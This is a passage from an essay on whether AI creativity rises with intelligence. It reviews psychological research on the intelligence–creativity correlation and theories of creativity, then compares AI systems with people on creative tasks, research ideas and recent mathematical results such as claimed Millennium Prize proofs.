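Psychologists call the condition that fails here measurement invariance. A test has it if it measures the same thing in the same way in two groups, so that people with equal ability get equal scores on average in either group. A mathematics test full of long English sentences lacks it if one group is still learning English, because for that group it is partly a reading test. Without measurement invariance, a difference in scores may not reflect a difference in ability.

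There are reasons to doubt that tests have this property between people and models. Mitchell notes that tests for people, such as the bar exam for lawyers, are designed for candidates who haven't memorised thousands of books and large parts of the internet. As with IQ tests, a model can therefore pass without the other abilities that people who pass usually have. The questions may also have been in the model's training data. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, so its scores on the older problems were partly a measure of memory.

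Sometimes a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Mitchell describes a program that learned to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones with high accuracy, partly because photographs of the malignant ones more often contained a ruler. A dermatologist with the same score would be much more useful in a clinic that doesn't photograph lesions with rulers, because the program would be less accurate there.

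We can still compare people and models at a particular task under realistic conditions, but all of this limits what we can infer from a human level drawn across a chart of AI progress. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added such levels to the scale that Ho and colleagues developed, and cautioned that a model at the "domain expert" level matches experts' accuracy only on the particular sets of closed-ended questions used. It planned to add scales for other abilities, such as abstract reasoning and handling messy real work, so that readers wouldn't think models exceed experts at everything.

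## Is creativity something other than intelligence?

A closed-ended question has an answer that the examiner already knows, but someone writing a sonnet or looking for a new antibiotic has no such answer to match. People or machines could therefore be excellent at answering closed-ended questions and poor at creative work. If that happened often, it would be a mistake to assume that creativity rises with intelligence.

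Psychologists usually define a creative idea as one that is both new and valuable. This excludes a random string of letters, which is worthless, and the answer to 7 times 8, which is useful but already known. "Idea" covers almost anything a person can come up with, including theories, recipes, jokes and jet engines.

In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden separates two meanings of "new". An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A child who works out that adding consecutive odd numbers from 1 always gives a square number is creative in the first sense only. Boden thinks psychologists should study the first sense, because the Greeks' earlier discovery makes no difference to how the child's mind works. People who expect AI to surpass human creativity usually mean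 the second sense. A machine that rediscovered all of known physics by itself would be extremely creative in the first sense, but it wouldn't add to human knowledge.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden describes three ways people come up with new ideas. The first is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump to readers who already knew about hearts and pumps. A computer can pair ideas at random forever, but very few of the pairs will have any point.

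The second way is to explore what Boden calls a conceptual space, a style of thinking with its own rules, such as the sonnet, chess or French cooking. Harold Cohen's program AARON, which he began in the late 1960s, explored a style of drawing and colouring well enough for major galleries to exhibit its pictures. Boden thinks that exploration makes up the vast majority of what professional artists and scientists do, and that even Mozart spent most of his time on it.

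The third is to transform the space by changing one of its rules. Nineteenth-century chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms. Under that rule benzene couldn't be a ring, but Kekulé proposed that it was one, and chemists then had a new class of molecules to explore.

The distinction between exploring and transforming is unclear. In a comment on another of Boden's essays, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), the AI researcher Alan Bundy gives the example of rugby. A team that invents a new tactic is exploring the game, and the board that changes the rules is transforming it. But the board is also exploring, because it is searching possible rules for ones that make the game safer or more exciting. Bundy adds that when a program changes its own rules, a programmer has usually decided beforehand which changes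 it can make, and so has done the hard part. Boden replies that the two are still different, because only transforming changes the rules of the space.

None of the three kinds of creativity ranks above the others. Boden counts Shakespeare's images as combinations, and nobody thinks less of them because he didn't invent a new kind of language. In 2009 she thought combining was the easiest kind for people but the hardest for computers, because finding an apt combination takes a huge store of knowledge about the world. Language models now learn from far more text than anyone could read, so the order of difficulty may have changed. A person could be better at one kind and a machine at another, and then we couldn't say which was more creative overall without deciding how much each kind matters.

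### Who decides what is valuable?

Many people have had their best ideas despised by others. Boden mentions Ignaz Semmelweis, whose colleagues reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands, and Vincent van Gogh, who sold only one painting in his lifetime.

Semmelweis's colleagues failed to see the value of his idea, but it was valuable from the start because clean hands would have saved the same lives whatever doctors thought. It is much harder to say what made van Gogh's paintings valuable before anyone valued them. In art, fashion and humour, whether a product is creative seems to depend partly on its audience. Serban, Kepes and colleagues (2023) accept this in *Cognitive ability and creativity*, where their definition requires a product to be new and useful "as defined within a social context".

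Boden concludes in the National Humanities Center essay that many arguments about creativity are disagreements about value. Suppose a machine composes a symphony that other machines rate highly but no human can follow. Whether it counts as a masterpiece may depend on which audience is judging. So the claim that AI will be more creative than we are is incomplete until someone says who the judges will be. The choice of judges matters less in medicine or engineering. A drug, for example, either cures the patient or doesn't, although people still have to decide which diseases are worth curing.

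### The correlation between intelligence and creativity

Most research on this question uses tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas from one prompt. In a typical test, people have a few minutes to think of unusual uses for a newspaper. The examiners count the ideas or ask judges to rate their originality.

In 2005, the psychologist Kyung Hee Kim combined the results of earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between creativity and intelligence. Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, combined 849 correlations from 34,610 people and got 0.25. Their figure is higher because, unlike Kim, they allowed for the unreliability of the tests, as Spearman did with his schoolboys' marks. The newer studies hadn't found a stronger link. Serban and colleagues, who looked only at adults and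 included measures of creative personality and creative products, found 0.27 among 65,829 people, or 0.33 after correction.

A correlation of 0.25 is easy to overestimate. Suppose that intelligence and creativity both follow bell curves. The top 2% in intelligence are on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. To find their average creativity, we multiply by the correlation:

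0.25 × 2.4 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean.

An average member of the top 2% in intelligence would therefore be more creative than about 73% of people. About 7% of this group would also be in the top 2% for creativity. That is more than three times the usual rate, but it also means that about 93% of the most creative 2% would be outside the top 2% in intelligence.

Intelligence and creativity look more strongly linked when they are measured better. The psychologist Paul Silvia reanalysed an old study of 151 children, which had reported a correlation of 0.09, and got 0.22 when he separated the children's abilities from errors in the tests. Gerwig and colleagues found that the correlation reached 0.31 to 0.37 under the best conditions, for example when testers told people to be creative and then scored the originality of their ideas. It was close to zero when testers presented the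 test as a game. In one study that Gerwig and colleagues describe, the correlation was 0.63 after allowing for measurement error, and the brain networks that predicted the two abilities shared 46% of their connections. If 0.63 were correct, the top 2% in intelligence would average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in creativity.

Some psychologists treat divergent thinking as one part of intelligence. Warne, Golightly and Black (2022), in *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, tried to settle whether intelligence tests and divergent thinking tests measure the same thing. They chose nine possible models before giving the tests, and none fitted the results well.

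Listing uses for a newspaper is also very different from writing a novel or developing a vaccine. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, looked at what people had made or discovered and found an average correlation with intelligence of only 0.16. The correlation was higher for science than for the arts or for everyday creativity such as cooking. The studies included few if any people as accomplished as Marie Curie or Frida Kahlo, because such people are too rare to turn up in ordinary surveys.

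The correlation is higher when psychologists measure original thinking more carefully and lower when they measure achievement, probably because achievement depends on much else. A person must choose creative work over a safer career, keep at it for years, and find someone who will publish or pay for it. Some of these obstacles are smaller for a machine, which doesn't need a safe career and can run for as long as someone pays for the electricity. If intelligence helps with having original ideas, the correlation of 0.16 may understate how much a machine would gain from greater intelligence.

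### Is there a point where more intelligence stops helping?

In 1967, the psychologist J. P. Guilford suggested that creativity and intelligence are more closely related among less intelligent people than among more intelligent ones. Later researchers usually put the point where the relationship weakens at an IQ of 120. If this threshold hypothesis is correct, and something similar is true of other minds, a superintelligence might be no more creative than a bright student.

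Kim found little support for a threshold at an IQ of 120. The average correlation between IQ and creativity scores was 0.24 below 120 and 0.20 above, a difference that could easily be chance. But nobody had a good reason for choosing 120. In 2013, Emanuel Jauk and colleagues estimated the threshold from the data, by fitting two straight lines to the scores of 297 people and finding where the lines should meet. The threshold was an IQ of about 85 for the number of ideas, 100 for having two original ideas, and 120 for having many. Since the threshold rose as the target became harder, each one may only show the IQ above which that target was too easy to distinguish between people.

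They found no threshold for creative achievement, and higher intelligence continued to help even among very able people. This result matters more for the question of superintelligence, although the measure was rough. *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance* explains that people rated themselves from 0 to 10 in eight fields, including cooking and sport, and that having sold some of their work gave them a 10.

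*Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (Chiang, Siu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test, with 9,358 students in a Hong Kong enrichment programme. The researchers found no change in the relationship between IQ and the number of ideas at an IQ of 120, but a possible change at 102. Below 102, students thought of about one more use for an object such as a newspaper or a pen for every ten additional IQ points, compared with one more for about every 36 points above it. The model with this bend fitted only slightly better than a straight line, and the researchers counted ideas without judging their quality.

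Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020), in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, think the hypothesis began as a misreading. Psychologists had said that intelligence is necessary for creativity but not sufficient, as height is for professional basketball. That implies that very few people will be low in intelligence and high in creativity, but not that the correlation between the two changes at any particular point.

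Karwowski, Dul and colleagues (2016) tested this version in *Is creativity without intelligence possible?*, using eight studies with 12,255 people, and concluded that intelligence is necessary. However, an ordinary correlation would produce nearly the same pattern. If the correlation were 0.25 and scores followed bell curves, only about one person in a sample of that size would be in both the bottom 2% for intelligence and the top 2% for creativity. Even if the two were unrelated, there would be only about five. The near absence of such people is therefore weak evidence that they couldn't exist.

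*A conditional threshold hypothesis for creative achievement* argues that the link between intelligence and achievement depends on other traits. It focuses on openness, roughly a person's appetite for new ideas and experiences. A clever person who dislikes anything unfamiliar may never use that cleverness to make something new.

### Terman's children

People who want to show that creativity and intelligence are different often cite Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist who adapted the first IQ test for American use. In 1921 he began following children with very high scores through their lives. *A Journey into Chaos* calls his study perhaps the strongest demonstration of the difference.

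In a book extract in Nautilus, the American psychologist Dean Keith Simonton writes that Terman chose 1,528 children with an average IQ of 151. Many became professors, doctors, lawyers and engineers, but none became a genius of the kind Terman had hoped for, and none won a Nobel Prize. Two boys he had tested and rejected, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, each won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Nature (2016) gives Shockley's score as 129.

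Terman's failure to select two future Nobel winners proves very little. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, simulated his search among 168,000 candidates and found that he was unlikely to pick future Nobel winners, mainly because there are so few of them and his minimum score was so high. A simple calculation shows why. Terman selected about 0.9% of the candidates. If the connection with IQ were so strong that a future winner was twenty times as likely as an average child to be selected, each of the two winners would still have had only an 18% chance, and Terman would have missed both about two times in three.

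Simonton adds that the more successful men in the study had about the same IQs as the less successful. But all the men had scored extremely high as children, and someone who compared only very tall basketball players might similarly conclude that height hardly matters. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) point out that researchers can detect the effect of differences within the top 1% only if they use a test hard enough to tell such people apart, study a large sample, measure several kinds of rare achievement and follow people for many years. In their long study of mathematically gifted children, those with the highest scores at about thirteen later earned more doctorates and patents than those who had only just reached the top 1%.

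Terman's student Catharine Cox worked backward from 301 famous people in history. She had raters estimate their childhood IQs from biographies and found a moderate correlation between IQ and fame. She also concluded that high intelligence with great persistence leads to more fame than the highest intelligence with a little less persistence. Simonton warns that her estimates often relied on early signs of the talent that later made the person famous, so part of the correlation may be circular.

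The evidence on people supports a real but modest link between intelligence and creativity, and gives no good reason to think that the link disappears at high levels of intelligence. Like g, this link describes how people differ from one another, so it doesn't show whether creativity requires something that all people have and a machine might lack.

### Creativity as search and evaluation

One family of theories implies that creativity needs nothing beyond what an intelligent problem-solver already has. In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thinking works like evolution. The thinker produces many variations without knowing which will succeed, tests them, and keeps the best. Campbell called the variations "blind", but they didn't have to be random. A radar beam that sweeps the whole sky is blind in his sense, because its path doesn't depend on where the aeroplane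 is.

Simonton later turned this into a formula for how creative an idea is:

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is how likely the person was at first to produce the idea, u is how useful the idea is, and v is how far the person already knew it would be useful. Each runs from 0 to 1. Suppose an inventor tries an unlikely material for a light bulb, with p at 0.1, u at 0.9 and v at 0.2. The idea scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65. If a second inventor finds the same material in a handbook that says it will work, v is 1, so the score is 0.

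The two light bulbs are identical, so this formula measures the process as well as the product. By this measure, the better a machine could foresee which ideas would work, the less creative it would be, and one with perfect foresight wouldn't be creative at all. But such a machine wouldn't need creativity. It would still produce more new and valuable things than we do, which is what most people who predict creative AI have in mind.

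The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theory that also explains why anyone would bother to look for new ideas. In his version, an agent works as follows:

1. It records everything it observes.
2. It tries to compress the record, by finding patterns that let it store the same information in fewer bits.
3. When it finds a new pattern, it rewards itself by the number of bits saved.
4. It chooses actions that it expects to lead to more such rewards.

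For example, a machine that films a thrown ball might need 10,000 bits to store the ball's positions. If it discovers that the path is a parabola, it can store the starting point, the speed and a few corrections in 2,000 bits, and its reward is the 8,000 bits it saves. A blank wall offers no reward because the machine can already compress it, and television static offers none because it can't be compressed. The machine therefore looks for data that it can learn to compress better. Schmidhuber thinks that the same drive explains science, art and jokes.

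This is a plausible account of curiosity but a less convincing one of value, because it measures what the agent learns, and what interests a very fast learner may mean nothing to us.

Evaluation is the difficult part for Campbell's theory too. Boden describes art programs that change their own rules at random and breed from the best results. A person picks the best in each generation, because nobody can state what makes a picture good clearly enough for the program to judge. Biochemists who use similar programs to design drugs can often state their criteria, so the program can do the picking. If creativity is search plus evaluation, we should expect machines to become creative first in fields where success is easy to check.

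### Does creativity need a life, an intention or a community?

Other theorists think creativity requires more than a search of this kind. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, a Hungarian-American psychologist, argued that it requires a person who produces something new, a domain such as music or physics with its own rules, and a field of experts, including editors, critics and curators, who decide what to accept into the domain. So he didn't think creativity was inside anyone's head. He said Raphael was creative in the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, when experts admired him, but not in between.

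That is hard to accept, since Raphael did nothing new in the nineteenth century. It seems simpler to say that only his reputation changed. In any case, the theory doesn't exclude machines. A program can learn a domain from human work, and a journal can accept its proofs. The program doesn't have to belong to the community that the theory requires.

Sean Kelly, a philosopher at Harvard, argues that the new method of composing Arnold Schoenberg developed in the 1920s was creative partly because people could find in it a vision of how things ought to be. A program that happened to print the same notes would have had no such vision. Mark Runco, a psychologist who helped establish the standard definition of creativity, has reached a similar view. He calls what AI produces "artificial creativity" and wants the definition to also require intention and authenticity.

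To test these proposals, suppose historians discover that a program wrote a piece we had attributed to Schoenberg. The notes are as new as before and sound the same, but no person meant anything by them. How much that matters depends on the product. It would hardly matter for a vaccine, but the recipient of a love letter would feel cheated, however well it was written.

Creativity also can't require intention at every stage. Kekulé said that the idea of the ring came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, and people don't intend their daydreams. The deliberate part was recognising that the idea might solve his problem and working out its consequences. A program that checks its own ideas does something similar, though it may not care about the result.

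Boden lists another common objection, that the creativity belongs to the programmer. Cohen's program AARON is a counterexample, at least to the simple version. Cohen called himself a first-class colourist but AARON a world-class one, and he admitted that it used colour schemes he wouldn't have dared to try. Boden thinks there is no clear answer to whether a computer could "really" be creative. If Runco's definition prevailed, a machine that outdid every living composer wouldn't count as creative, but composers could still lose commissions to it.

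### Creative output and creative agency

It is therefore useful to distinguish creative output from creative agency. Creative output is producing new things that some audience values. Creative agency is deciding what to make for reasons of one's own, caring whether it succeeds, and being answerable for it. A four-year-old who paints a purple dog because she wants one has some creative agency, but people outside her family would see almost no creative output.

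Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a machine could qualify on its output alone. If the question is whether AI will make better discoveries or write better novels, agency matters only if the machine needs it to do the work. It might need some, since choosing a good problem is often the hardest part of research, but a machine could perhaps choose well without caring about the answer.

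Agency matters more to those who see AI as our descendant. Moravec took comfort in the idea that machines would carry on our culture, but the members of a culture usually care about it. If a successor produced better symphonies than ours but nobody in its world had wanted to write them or enjoyed hearing them, it would surpass us in output but lack something every human composer has had. Judges can compare symphonies without knowing who or what made them, but they can't test for agency this way, because a program that cared about nothing could produce the same symphony as a composer who cared about every note.

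## How does the creativity of AI systems compare with that of people so far?

Researchers have two kinds of evidence about the creativity of AI systems. They can give people and machines the same small task and compare the results using judges or a formula. They can also look at what AI systems have contributed to fields such as mathematics and biology, where the problems matter more but people and machines weren't given an equal chance to solve them.

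### Naming unrelated words

Many of the experiments use the Divergent Association Task, which Jay Olson and colleagues published in 2021. Participants try to list ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program takes the first seven valid words and calculates the score as the average distance in meaning between each pair. It treats two words as close if they tend to appear in similar contexts, so listing both "cat" and "dog" lowers the score.

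Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people on this task. GPT-4 ranked lower when Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues later compared several models with 100,000 people. It beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people averaged higher than every model, and the top tenth were even further ahead. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is at about the 79th percentile, so GPT-4 scored below that. Chen and Ding's figure is for GPT-4 when it always chose its most probable next word, which may explain part of the difference.

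Other tests also show that models match or beat the average person but usually fall short of outstanding people. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) tested 14 models and found that all of them beat the average person at thinking of unusual uses for objects. But only 0.28% of the models' answers reached the level of the top 10% of human answers, and the newer models did no better than those of 18 to 24 months earlier. In *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025), participants started from a given word and built a chain of associations. Twenty leading models matched people in general, but a group of professionals did better than the models, and the best person scored 0.85 against 0.83 for the best model.

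A recent comparison, *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), instead found that people had a lower average score than every model across three tasks that involved connecting ideas. The models produced a valid factual association 59% of the time and people 22%. For analogies, the figures were 53% and 33%. This test rewards the kind of general knowledge that Boden thought computers lacked in 2009. Models tended to name famous people and places and to link them by who wrote or studied what, while people used everyday objects and feelings.

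*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reviews such comparisons and finds that they contradict one another, probably because their methods differ. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) also points out that the word-listing test mainly captures novelty. It uses as a baseline a program that picks words at random from a large dictionary. Random words are mostly unrelated, so such a program can score well without having any ideas. As with IQ tests, a high score may therefore mean less for a machine than for a person.

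The broadest summary is *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis by Niklas Holzner and colleagues that combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. The average difference in creativity between AI and people was 0.05 standard deviations, which is practically zero. People who worked with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than people who worked alone, so a randomly chosen person with AI would outscore a randomly chosen person without it about 58% of the time.

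So the models of 2023 to 2025 were about as good as an ordinary person at small creative tasks, and worse than the most creative people. These studies are too old to show how creative the models of late 2026 are. They are also weak evidence about larger works such as novels, because they tested tasks like listing unrelated nouns.

### Fiction in another writer's style

In a test closer to real writing, described in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues asked both writers from graduate creative-writing programmes and the AI systems ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing who or what had written them.

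When the models worked only from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages for both style and quality, while ordinary readers were divided. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, at a typical cost of $81 per author. After that, the experts preferred the AI passages, judging them much closer to the author's style and somewhat better written. The extra training had removed features that identified the earlier passages as AI-written, such as a high density of clichés.

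This is strong evidence that a model can write a page that experts prefer to a trained writer's page. But the task was to imitate a style that a human author had already invented, and the judges gave marks for staying close to it. The experiment doesn't show whether a model could invent a style worth imitating, or keep a reader interested for 300 pages. The results also depended heavily on who was judging, since passages that experts disliked did reasonably well with everyone else.

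### Better stories that are more alike

In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. About 600 readers then rated the stories. Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas scored 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than those written without help. The least creative writers gained the most, and the most creative gained little. But the stories by people with access to AI were more similar to one another.

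Every story can become more novel while the collection becomes less varied, because each reader sees only a few stories. If an AI system suggests to fifty writers the same plot about a pirate with a talking map, it may seem fresh to fifty different readers who each meet it once, but anyone who read all fifty stories would soon tire of it.

Whether this matters depends on how we use the results. Someone who wants one good bedtime story is better off with the AI's help, but a publisher looking for one outstanding book among a hundred may be worse off. If readers' ratings of unaided stories follow a bell curve with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, the best of a hundred will typically score about 8.5. If AI raises the average to 6.5 but halves the spread, the best will score only about 7.8. This is only a possibility, since Doshi and Hauser didn't find that their best writers got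 worse. But Holzner and colleagues found that AI reduced the variety of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, a much bigger effect than the improvement in quality.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claims that AI models give similar answers even when people aren't involved. The researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each, and reported that nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. If models from different companies produce the same few ideas, asking a second model adds less variety than asking a second person would.

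In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) questioned the evidence for the hivemind claim. They re-examined the models' answers about time and found that the answers don't fall into two groups. They also objected to the baseline, which was how similar the models' answers to unrelated questions are. Two answers about time will resemble each other more than answers to unrelated questions do, whoever wrote them. Some extra similarity remained after a stricter comparison, and different prompts reliably made the answers more varied. They leave open whether the hivemind is real. The most useful baseline would be many people's answers to the same question, and many of those answers would probably mention a river too.

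### Research ideas before and after anyone tries them

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto ran the best-known blind comparison of research ideas in 2024. They recruited more than a hundred researchers who study how computers process language. Some wrote proposals on seven topics, and others reviewed the proposals without knowing which came from a model. The AI system looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed the duplicates, and ranked the rest in a tournament. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas for each topic were distinct.

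The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts' (5.6 versus 4.8 out of 10), though perhaps slightly less feasible. They were rating proposals, which can sound original but fail when carried out. Many people nevertheless took the ratings as a sign that AI had overtaken researchers at having ideas.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts each carried out an idea that the organisers had assigned at random, without choosing between human and AI ideas. Reviewers then scored the finished research. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes in score:

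| | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

At the proposal stage, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective than the human ideas, rating them 6.00 to 4.83. After experts had tried the ideas, the AI's were rated lower, 4.13 to 4.78, although a difference that small could be due to chance. The study shows that the AI's lead disappeared when reviewers could see experimental results and no longer had to guess, but it doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

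A creative idea has to be valuable as well as new, and the AI system had done best on the part that reviewers could judge from a written proposal. Its method of selection may have made this worse, because a system that picks a few ideas out of thousands for looking good will tend to pick ones that look better than they are. Using another AI as the judge wouldn't obviously help, because reviews by language models give too much weight to technical correctness and too little to novelty, according to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026).

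Kirgis and colleagues set a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to AI agents, systems that can plan and act for long periods without supervision. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the programming and ran the experiments without human help, but made little progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the agents' work and rejected both results.

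These graders knew the questions better than anyone, but they might have favoured their own approaches. Two papers are a small sample, and more capable models have come out since July. Even so, the agents' difficulty is informative because the programming was the part with a clear test of success. A program either runs or crashes, but researchers have no such test early in a project for whether an experiment is relevant.

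### Move 37 and Erdős's problems

The record so far fits the prediction that machines will become creative first where success is easy to check. Developers can use such checks to train a model through repeated attempts, as TechSpot explains, but this is harder to do for creative writing or ethics.

The first famous example came in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Professionals would have considered AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game a mistake, and the program estimated the chance that a human would play it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and commentators came to admire the move. People had invented go, and its rules decided who won, but the move came from the program, which had improved by playing against itself. Two games later, Lee won with a move that AlphaGo had also given about a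 one in 10,000 chance of being played.

Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step, is the nearest thing in mathematics to the rules of go. If the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, a proof that passes is almost certainly correct. Many of the problems that AI companies have tackled come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, counts more than 600 as unsolved.

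Early claims were unreliable. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He deleted his post after Bloom explained that the model had found published solutions that Bloom hadn't known about. The literature search was useful, but GPT-5 hadn't solved the problems itself.

OpenAI's result of May 2026 was much more impressive. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that if we draw points on a sheet of paper, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one inch apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An OpenAI model proved him wrong. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, was impressed, and a colleague of his spoke of the model's "ingenious ideas". In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances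 in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems that had seen no progress for at least ten years. The company said that each solution had cost less than $2,000, but, as Willison (2026) noted, it didn't say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

Epoch AI designed a benchmark to answer that kind of question, using 68 unsolved problems that Bloom considered both difficult and important. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two and four other models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five.

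A list of successes can mislead because it leaves out the cost of the failures. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, less than a mathematician earns in a month. But Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on all its attempts, or about $44,000 for each of the five solutions. It had tried most of the remaining problems two to five times without success.

These figures went out of date within weeks. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its work on fluid equations. Counts of the results in this release range from 377 in Quanta Magazine to 706 in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of Bloom's 68 problems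 had a solution by the end of October, many of them from this release.

Bloom had picked only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal if a person had found it. AI solved a quarter of them in about two months, after they had gone unsolved for decades. No human mathematician has ever produced results at that rate. But checking has lagged behind. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, noted in mid-November that nobody had yet run the strictest tests on many of the Lean proofs.

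### Three Millennium Prize problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems. People had solved only one of them before 2026. Since September, AI systems have contributed to claims about three more.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and there is a $1 million prize for proving whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof under the direction of the company's mathematicians. The proof uses an outside force that pushes the fluid, which the official rules allow. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* quotes the Clay institute as saying the problem had "apparently been settled", though the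 institute's review will take a long time. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

The approach wasn't entirely new. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleged that OpenAI had learned of the progress he was making with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and then adopted their method. Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept drafts in OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents hadn't seen the work before it was published and that the drafts couldn't have influenced the system.

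In October, Anders Hansen of Cambridge and two colleagues showed that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't match the proof in its written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI suggests its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). So the answer looks right, but a mathematician who studies the paper to learn why may be studying the wrong argument.

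The second problem concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind most of particle physics. OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved that the theory is mathematically sound, which is half of the prize problem. A committee of five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code stated the right problem. They admitted that they didn't fully understand the written version. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the model mostly contributed an enormous amount of skilled work, using an approach that a person had found. Witten thinks the other half of the problem is far from a solution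 because it has no comparable approach to build on.

The third problem is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In August, Claude had managed only a partial result on a related question, after 650 ideas that didn't work. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American then that he saw no way to get from that result to the hypothesis. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the next day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers.

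Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including some that Alpöge says he hasn't yet mastered. He warns in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* that his own summary of those parts may make no sense. We therefore can't credit this proof to Claude alone, and nobody knows whether Claude would have found it with a less expert partner, or none.

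It is also too early to say whether the proof contains fundamentally new ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because its proof would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. On a first look, he found that the proof draws on much existing work in several advanced areas. It could still connect those areas in a new way, and such connections are among the most valuable things mathematicians produce. But someone has to understand the proof to know whether it does, and Tao considers it among the least readable of the new AI-assisted results.

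In one sense, AI has already surpassed people in creativity. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is new and valuable by any standard, and generations of brilliant people had failed to find one. A 940-page human attempt appeared on the same day, and within hours readers using AI had found problems in it. But mathematicians want to know why a statement is true as well as whether it is. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Maynard was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying". The Clay institute hasn't decided whether to pay the prize, because it wrote the rules before AI could do this kind of work.

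### Who discovered the enzyme system?

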